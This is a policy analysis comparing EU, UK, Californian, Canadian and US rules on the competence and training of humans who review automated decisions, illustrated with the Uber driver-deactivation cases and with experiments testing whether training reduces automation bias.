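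An interview can be useful. A driver might explain that a suspiciously long route was a diversion around a closed road, which the software could not have detected. But an interviewer who does not understand the fraud rules may hear the explanation and still follow the software. If regulators treat an interview as sufficient, companies may train people to hold conversations rather than to assess evidence.

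Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The court limited this right to decisions that fall under Article 22, so the three successful drivers could demand an explanation and the fourth could not. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that proves its reviewer competent avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain.

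ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, describes an October 2023 district court ruling on two of the drivers. Uber had already lost the case and been ordered to explain its decisions. It responded with more information about the human review but little about the software, and argued again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge refused to reopen that question and held that Uber owed €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

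### A fine where nobody reviewed the decision

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations, mainly under the same article. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has since stopped the violations.

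Uber has appealed the Dutch regulator's fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that the fine is disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. The Dutch regulator therefore did not have to judge any reviewer's knowledge, and the size of the fine does not indicate what a company would pay for using an incompetent reviewer.

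The fine shows that the timing of a review matters. If the software blocks a driver on Monday and an excellent reviewer restores the account on Thursday, the driver still loses income for the days in between. The Dutch authority considered even the temporary block a significant decision. A company that relies on human review would therefore have to carry it out before the first block, or find an exception in Article 22 that allows the software to act alone before a review.

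### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has added an explicit competence requirement for companies such as Uber. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms that organise work through an app or website, and its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee the effects of automated decisions and to evaluate them at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. Platforms must have enough staff to do this effectively. The overseers must have "the competence, training, and authority necessary" for their function, in the wording quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. That function includes overriding automated decisions. The article also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their function.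 The AI Act gives overseers no comparable protection.

Another paragraph of Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This is stricter than the GDPR, because a platform cannot avoid the requirement by obtaining the worker's consent. But the paragraph does not expressly require that person to be competent. The competence requirement applies to the people in charge of "oversight and evaluation", and a platform might argue that it does not cover a clerk who signs deactivations, because that is a different job. This argument is weak, since a clerk who cannot assess a case has hardly decided it, and the reasoning in the Uber judgment supports that view.

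Article 11 adds a second competent person. A driver can ask the platform to explain a decision, and the contact person who discusses it must also have the necessary competence, training and authority. If the platform has suspended or closed the account, it must give its reasons in writing. The driver can then request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. These rights would produce some of the evidence that was missing in Amsterdam, because a platform would have a written reason and a reply for each disputed case.

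EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, and 2 December 2029 for its review. A directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so if a country has missed the deadline, an overseer dismissed by a private platform for overriding its software cannot sue the platform under Article 10. She would have to rely on existing employment law, which national courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or claim compensation from the state. Her protection therefore depends on which country's law governs her job. Even in countries that met the deadline, the new duties are only days old, too new to provide evidence of whether they improve decisions.

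### Does oversight shift the blame?

A person with the power to override a system is also convenient to blame when it fails. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator tends to be held responsible for an automated system's failure, even if they had little control over what happened. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

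One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the situation and received much of the blame. A fraud reviewer can find herself in a similar position. If her screen shows a high score and a list of broken rules, but leaves out the road closure that explains them, she may approve the deactivation of an innocent driver under her name, although someone else chose what she could see.

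The directive's protection from dismissal is meant for the overseer who overrides the software and annoys her manager, whereas Elish is mainly concerned with the operator who fails to prevent a mistake. A reviewer who approved a wrong deactivation in good faith could argue that she too was exercising her function, but the platform would probably reply that it was punishing poor work. Even an overseer who does override may struggle to prove why the platform dismissed her, especially if checking cases properly has made her slower than her colleagues. Article 10 also does not prevent a platform from telling an angry driver that a trained member of staff made the decision.

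Article 22 better answers part of the objection. Fines under the GDPR fall on the organisation that controls the data, and in Amsterdam the reviewers' apparent lack of involvement counted against Uber. If a court will disregard a reviewer who lacked competence or real influence, the company cannot easily use her as a shield. But this protection is strongest for the reviewers who are least equipped. Once the company has trained a reviewer and given her authority, the decision legally counts as human, and the company can more plausibly present a mistake as hers.

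The directive's rule on sufficient staff probably does the most to meet Elish's objection, because it makes the platform responsible for the conditions in which the reviewer works. The objection applies directly to reviewers who have a certificate but no time to review properly.

### The United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime based on safeguards. Companies may now let software take most significant decisions alone if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter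 limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

These rules apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define the phrase or mention the reviewer's competence or training. Under the Act, anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

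This leaves most of the detail to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version that summer. Lawyers' summaries of the UK test focus on the reviewer's influence over the decision. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a decision falls outside the rules if a person reviews it and has discretion to alter it, "rather than simply rubber-stamping" it. Chambers and Partners, writing about recruitment, adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

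Competence matters indirectly in this test, because a reviewer who does not understand a fraud score has formal discretion but no basis for using it. In its earlier guidance on AI, the ICO explicitly expected reviewers to have the competence to go against a recommendation. Practice seems to fall short of this. In the impact assessment for its new draft, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

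### California: knowing how to interpret the output

California's regulations say more about what the reviewer has to know. They implement the state's consumer privacy law and cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output without human involvement. As JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* sets out, human involvement requires a reviewer who:

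1. knows how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
2. reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information;
3. has the authority to make or change the decision.

All three conditions must hold. The first is narrower than "competence" under the European guidelines, but a business can test it more easily. For example, a fraud score of 90 might mean a 90% chance of fraud, or only that 90% of drivers have a lower score. If one driver in a hundred commits fraud, nine out of ten drivers in the top tenth of scores are innocent, even if that group includes everyone who commits fraud. A reviewer who mistakes a percentile for a probability will approve far too many deactivations, and a short written test would reveal the mistake.

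A reviewer can know what a score means without being good at investigating fraud. The second condition partly addresses this gap by requiring her to analyse other relevant information as well. The regulations do not set a minimum time for each case, require practice on known errors or mention automation bias.

The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules during drafting, so the definition depends on what a technology does, and a simple list of fraud rules can qualify. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. From then on, a business whose reviewer fails the test will generally have to notify people in advance, explain the technology's role if they ask, and let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a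 human. The person who hears the appeal must also know how to interpret the technology's output.

### One reviewer, 300 deactivations a day

Applying these tests to the same person shows how far they differ in practice. A ride-hailing platform employs a reviewer who approves 300 permanent deactivations in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She has taken a two-day course, understands the fraud score and can reject any deactivation with one click. Her screen shows the score, the rules that the driver allegedly broke and a map of recent trips. She does not contact drivers and rarely has time to open their messages.

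Under Article 22, the reviewer has real authority and the platform can document her training, which is more than Uber managed. However, her review is weak because she does not consider all the relevant data and the drivers cannot respond before she decides. A court that followed the Amsterdam judgment would probably treat most of her decisions as automated. The platform could interview every driver, as in the fourth driver's case, but 300 interviews of 15 minutes each would take 75 hours a day, the full working time of ten reviewers.

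Under the Platform Work Directive, a court could ask whether one person was enough for the work, without having to decide whether the reviewer was meaningfully involved. The platform would find 96 seconds a case hard to defend, however well it had trained her. If she slowed down to read drivers' messages and the platform disciplined her for missing her target, she could also invoke the Directive's protection for overseers.

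The UK result is less certain. She meets the basic conditions because she acts before the permanent deactivation takes effect and has discretion to refuse it. But the decision relies heavily on profiling, and a regulator might well conclude that she is rubber-stamping. In California, she satisfies the first and third conditions but probably fails the second, because she seldom looks at information beyond the software's output.

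| Test | Where she is weakest | Likely result | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and WP251 | Ignores relevant data, including drivers' replies | Fails | Deactivation is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Too few staff for effective oversight | Fails | Platform breaches the national law that implements the directive |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Little real use of her discretion | Uncertain, probably fails | Deactivation is usually lawful, with safeguards |
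| California regulations | Does not analyse other relevant information | Probably fails | Notice, explanation and an opt-out or appeal |

More training would change little in any row of the table, since her main problem is lack of time. The number 300 alone doesn't show whether she has enough of it. If most of the drivers had used obviously forged licences, 96 seconds might be enough, but a dispute over suspicious routes could take an hour. To defend her workload, a platform would need to know which kinds of case she handles and how many mistakes she catches in each kind, but none of the four tests expressly requires it to measure this.

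## Canadian and US government rules on training staff who oversee automated decisions

European and Californian rules call for competent reviewers but leave companies to decide how to train them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, gives federal departments more specific instructions. It sorts automated systems into four impact levels and requires more training as the level rises.

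The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive still applies when an officer in a Canadian department makes the final decision, because it also covers systems that only support decisions, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a competent reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22.

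### How a questionnaire sets the impact level

A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system and again before launch. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page last updated in May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

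The level depends on much more than the harm a wrong decision could do. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, but zero on everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be placed in Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a simple program that uses tidy data can still make very serious decisions.

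Under the guidance, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they cannot answer. This gives them no credit for precautions they are unsure about, but it is lenient on risks, because a danger they have not investigated is scored as if it were small.

### What training each level requires

The 2023 text requires "adequate" training for employees in a system's design, function and implementation, so that they can review, explain and oversee it. An appendix specifies what this means at each level. In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed different requirements.

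| Level | Approximate points out of 169 | Training in the 2023 text | Training proposed in November 2024 | Who may decide (both texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 42 | None | Basic training for each role | The system alone |
| II | 43 to 84 | Documentation on the system | Basic training for each role | The system alone |
| III | 85 to 126 | Documentation and completed courses | Recurring training for each role, including technical aspects | A human |
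| IV | 127 to 169 | Documentation, recurring courses and a means of verifying completion | Same as Level III | A human |

The proposal would extend training to everyone who develops, uses or manages a system or makes decisions relating to it, even at Level I. But it would drop the requirement to verify that staff have completed the training.

The government has since revised the directive. The May 2026 guidance refers to a second reporting duty and to the approval of updated assessments, both found in the 2024 proposal but not in the 2023 text. However, the guidance's section numbers match neither document, so the final training rule may differ from the proposed one.

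Neither the 2023 text nor the proposal specifies how often "recurring" training must take place, so a course every ten years would arguably qualify. Both still go further than the AI Act, which does not require deployers to repeat an overseer's training.

### A benefits system at each level

Suppose a department builds a system that only sorts disability benefit claims into queues. It scores 35 points (21%, Level I), so under the 2023 text the staff who use it need no training. If the department then lets the system check documents and calculate payments, the score rises to 60 points (36%, Level II), and the staff must receive documentation explaining how the system works.

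Next, the system starts to recommend whether to refuse a claim. It now scores 90 points (53%, Level III). The officers must complete courses, a human must make each final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the launch. If the department later extends the system to medical records and the withdrawal of lifelong support, it might score 130 points (77%, Level IV). Officers must then take recurring courses, the department must be able to verify completion, and the Treasury Board must approve the system.

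The deduction for precautions can reduce the training requirement. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the tool reduces the 90 points to 76.5, or 45%, and the system that recommends refusals falls to Level II. The officers then need only documentation, and the directive would also allow the system to refuse claims without an officer. Under the 2024 proposal, the officers would still get some basic training, but not the recurring and technical parts.

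Most of the precautions concern data, records, consultation and privacy. These do not make an untrained officer better at spotting a wrong recommendation, even if there is a case for rewarding a careful department with lighter duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes, among its questions about precautions, whether the department has provided training on appropriate use and the risks of automation bias. If a "yes" earns points, training the officers could help move the system to a level where the directive no longer requires them to take a course.

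Two Government of Canada assessments of systems for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit, show that a system's impact level depends on the scoring scale as well as the points it receives. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system meant to reduce a backlog of cases give it 27 risk points and Level II. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the workload give it 30 points but only Level I.

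The two results cannot both be right on the same scale, because the first requires a maximum below 108 points and the second a maximum of at least 120. The departments probably used different versions of the questionnaire, since the Secretariat has repeatedly updated the criteria and the scoring, as Kaye (2024) describes in *AI Governance on the Ground*. On the current 169-point scale, both scores would fall in Level I, although the current questionnaire might also give each system more points. Under the 2023 text, the difference between the two reported levels determines whether staff must receive any information about the system.

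### What "verifying completion" proves

If 200 officers use the benefits system at Level IV, the department can meet the 2023 requirement with a spreadsheet of their names and course completion dates. The spreadsheet shows attendance, the second-weakest of the five kinds of evidence. If officers had to pass a quiz to complete the course, it would count as the stronger evidence of a knowledge test. The documentation required at Level II is the weakest kind.

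A completion record is still useful because it shows which officers have had no training and would give a court evidence to examine. Uber lost a case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers knew. But the record doesn't show whether an officer who finished every module now accepts every refusal the system recommends.

The directive does not prevent a department from going further, for example by testing each officer's proficiency on 60 old claims. At six minutes a claim, the test would take six hours per officer, or 1,200 hours for all 200. This is about eight months of one person's working time, which is modest for a system that can end someone's income.

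The question about automation bias provides even weaker evidence than the spreadsheet, because the department answers for itself with only a yes or a no. During the design phase, it states only whether it will provide the training, so a "yes" before launch does not show how many officers attended, how long the course lasted or whether it included practice. Under the guidance, departments should be ready to supply documents on request, so a false answer carries some risk. Researchers have separately tested in trials whether such a course changes what officers do.

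Another question is whether the department logs when someone overrides the system. The 2024 proposal would require departments to document overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and to use these records to find and correct problems. The records could provide evidence from live work, which is the strongest kind. An override rate means little by itself, but a department could compare it with the number of successful appeals. If claimants win 300 appeals against refusals that the system recommended, and officers overrode only five such recommendations in the same period, the officers are missing errors that an appeal body can see.

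### How far departments comply

Departments must publish their assessments on the government's open data website, so it is fairly easy to see whether they completed the questionnaire, but much harder to see whether they met the training duty. A published assessment shows which requirements apply, but the department normally publishes it before the system goes live, so it cannot show whether officers hired two years later took the course.

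The immigration department stated in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question from Parliament, that nobody had found it or any of its employees in breach of the directive. It also reported that it had published more impact assessments than any other department and had received a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the Management Accountability Framework, the government's regular review of how departments are managed. This is good evidence that the department takes the paperwork seriously. But the reply does not describe anyone testing its officers, and the lack of recorded breaches could mean either that the department complies or that nobody has looked closely.

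The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to have wanted to know more about what departments do. Its 2024 proposal would require the Chief Information Officer of Canada to monitor how the policy is working and recommend improvements to departments. The 2023 text does not list this task for that officer, although it requires departments to monitor their own systems.

The overall compliance rate is hard to calculate. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, reports that the federal register of AI systems lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Dividing the number of published assessments by 400 would make compliance look much worse than it is, because the register includes systems that departments are only considering or developing, and many uses of AI, such as translating documents, involve no decision about a person's rights.

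### Who checks, and what follows from a breach

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior official who also wants the system to launch on time, is the first person responsible. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance across government. Under the 2024 proposal, the assistant deputy minister would also have to approve a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of what departments reported.

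Outside experts must review systems at Level II or above, and the department must publish their findings or a summary. The 2023 text does not require the experts to examine the staff or their training. The proposal would extend their review to the impact assessment and its supporting documents, so an expert could at least question a department that answered "yes" about training without providing a course.

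A breach can lead to any measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, the main law on how the government manages its money. The 2023 text refers to a general compliance framework that sets out consequences for institutions and individuals. The proposal would delete this section from the directive, although the framework would presumably still apply.

Someone who loses a benefit has much less power to enforce the training rule. As Mabkhout explains, a directive is an internal administrative rule, and breaking it normally brings administrative rather than judicial sanctions. It gives outsiders no rights unless a statute provides otherwise. A claimant whose officer never took the required course could not win just by proving that. She would have to challenge the refusal itself, for example as unreasonable or procedurally unfair, and use the missing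 training as evidence. The Uber drivers had a stronger position because the GDPR gave them a right they could enforce in court.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The United States has a single tier of strict duties, for "high-impact" AI systems, instead of Canada's four levels. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would normally qualify, while one that sorts claims into queues probably would not.

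US agencies must give the people who operate high-impact AI enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it properly and manage its risks. Requiring assessment may make this rule stronger than the Canadian one, because an agency cannot assess an operator just by recording that she attended a course. But the memorandum does not prescribe a pass mark or a form of assessment, so one agency could test its officers on claims with planted errors while another could set a ten-question quiz.

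Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had implemented this training and the memorandum's other minimum practices. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer waives the practice. The officer can do so for a particular system after finding, in writing, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Training staff would rarely make a benefits system riskier, so an agency that wanted to skip it would probably have to rely on the second ground, for instance during a sudden surge in claims. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. Limited pilot projects can also be exempt.

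The memorandum gave agencies 180 days to publish compliance plans and requires them to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The plans were due about six months before the deadline for the minimum practices, so they describe what agencies intended to do. OMB would have to ask for the results of a benefits officer's assessment to find out whether she can recognise a wrong recommendation. It can do so because agencies must be ready to report on the minimum practices on request.

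The US requirement to stop using a non-compliant system is harsher than any consequence the Canadian directive specifies. But the US agency itself decides whether a system is high-impact, whether its operators are well enough trained and whether to grant a waiver. In Canada, Treasury Board ministers must approve a Level IV system before it launches, so someone outside the department has a chance to ask about training. A US claimant who is refused a benefit is in much the same position as a Canadian one. She generally cannot sue to enforce an OMB memorandum, and would have to challenge the refusal under the law that created the benefit or under the constitutional right to due process.

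## Trials of whether training protects people from automation bias

Canada's impact questionnaire has a question on whether departments train staff in the risks of automation bias, and the EU AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. Both rules are based on the assumption that people who have learned about the bias will act differently when a system gives them bad advice. Psychologists have tested it for at least 25 years, first on students in flight simulations and more recently on doctors and schoolchildren using ChatGPT.

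A good test compares trained people with untrained people and gives both groups a mix of correct and incorrect advice from the machine. Researchers need the untrained group to tell what the training changed, and the correct advice to distinguish trained people who can spot errors from those who have simply stopped trusting the machine. Few experiments meet both conditions, and a recent trial on doctors lacks the untrained group.

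### Trained doctors and planted errors in Lahore

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025 by a team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult the usual reference works and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the chatbot's unmodified recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

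According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points towards the main score for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
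|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which everyone received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the cases with flawed advice, twice the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points. The drop was presumably larger among physicians who read a flawed recommendation, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

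Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. The Lahore trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, but it had no effect if they would have lost 14.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point gap may be due to missing assistance rather than automation bias. Correct advice probably raised the scores of the physicians who received it. A physician who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have had less correct advice to draw on, and might have scored lower without being misled.

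The interval is narrow for a trial of 44 physicians because the researchers planned to compare the 264 cases rather than the physicians. The recommendations were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. People tend to check less carefully when errors are rare, so the trial may understate how often trained doctors would follow a wrong recommendation in ordinary work.

### What a warning changes

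An older experiment did include people without special training. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, describes how 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press, but failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. All the students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published what appears to be the same experiment in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

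The students received one of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, with an explanation of commission and omission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the group that learned about the two kinds of error did significantly better than the others. It made about a third fewer commission errors than the group given ordinary instructions. Simply telling participants to verify had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive.

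None of this reduced omission errors. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their instructions. This may be because a wrong directive gives people a moment to remember the warning, whereas nothing prompts them to look when the aid fails to announce an event.

Students could notice such events on their own. In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did the same tasks with or without the aid. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and those without it missed 0.18. Students using the aid estimated that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Those who thought the aid was less accurate did make fewer errors, but a course that only lowers people's opinion of a system is an unreliable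 way to make them check it.

Adding a second crew member did not help either, as pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. This is discouraging for the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, but the comparison is imperfect. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems and worked with the pilot, whereas the Act requires two people to verify the match separately.

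Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. So this is correct if they mean that training cannot eliminate the bias, but too strong if they mean that it has no effect. A reduction of a third may still be optimistic for office work. Skitka's students heard the explanation shortly before the test, and they could detect a wrong directive by checking a gauge they knew to be completely reliable, which a loan officer does not have.

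A general warning to be sceptical seems to help less than a specific explanation, since it does not tell people which recommendations to doubt. Peters and Scharlau ran two experiments in which people classified images with an AI adviser whose quality the researchers gradually reduced. TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, reports that encouraging participants to distrust the adviser did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

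### Letting people experience failures

A trainer can also let people see a system fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared this with a warning alone. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group. It missed two of ten faults for the other, and the experimenter told the students after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults.

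In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% also missed it, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced them. Each group had only about a dozen people, so one student more or less would change these percentages by eight to ten points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

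The gap between the groups had nearly closed by the thirteenth fault, which the aid also missed. In the warned group, 22.2% overlooked it, compared with 18.2% of the experienced group, the same share as before. The warned students had learned nearly as much from one failure during the test as the others had from the special training. At work, however, the first failure may be the one that causes harm, and an overseer who never finds out that she missed it may learn nothing from it.

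Experiencing missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. The aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, and 74% of all the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Four-fifths of these students had not looked up all the information needed to verify the diagnosis. The other fifth had looked up all of it and still followed the wrong advice. On earlier faults, when the aid was right, students who later caught the misdiagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

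Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which training included false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Participants who had seen the false diagnoses learned to distrust the particular function that had failed, so they checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when it raised no alarm.

This specificity is partly useful, because an officer who distrusts everything is no use. But it means a training designer has to know in advance how a system fails. For a CV-screening system, the exercises would need to include good applicants it rejects, weak ones it recommends and doubtful qualifications it does not flag. They would also need revising after any update that changes how the system fails.

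Experience with a poor system may not be enough to protect people from automation bias. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. Bahner's students had the advantage of being told what they had missed.

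### Short courses for people who use chatbots

Most organisations teach AI literacy with a text or a short course rather than a simulator. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors to either a control group or a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

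The students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, the text made them reject more of the correct recommendations. An experiment that used only wrong advice would have missed this over-correction. The students who read the text were, if anything, worse off, but professionals who know their field may differ a good deal from schoolchildren solving puzzles.

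A longer course with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils at a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils learned why chatbots produce wrong answers and practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the response and revising the prompt. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information.

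| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The small difference for complete prompts could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the workshop made pupils reject everything. Pupils who attended it also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems. However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who had attended were absent for the test. The experiment also measured how well pupils questioned a chatbot, which is a related but different skill from catching a planted error.

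The two studies differ in the pupils' age, the tasks, the measures and the method of assignment, as well as in whether pupils practised or read, so they do not establish that practice caused the difference in results. But their results fit those from the simulators, where a specific explanation or a direct experience of failure helped more than a general instruction.

People's own accounts of how they use AI do not reliably show whether a course has worked. In Clerc's study, questionnaire scores on attitudes to AI and on general self-monitoring did not reliably predict which pupils would check the chatbot or do well. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found something similar among 185 medical students. After a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, first alone and then with a chatbot. Accuracy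 rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had improved their answers. All of them had heard the lecture, so the study cannot measure its effect.

A much longer education may have a larger effect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to complete a target-identification task. After giving a first answer, the cadets received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The cadets' education about AI and decisions with grave consequences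 may explain the difference, but so may the academy's selection of cadets, their expectation of using such systems in combat, or the fact that fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

There is little evidence on how long any benefit lasts. Skitka's and Bahner's students were tested in the same session as their training, and Clerc's pupils were tested two days later. A department that trains its officers once a year is relying on the effect to last a year, about 180 times as long as the longest of these gaps. It may well last, particularly if officers use what they learned every day, but these comparisons don't show that it does.

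### Changing what people see and when

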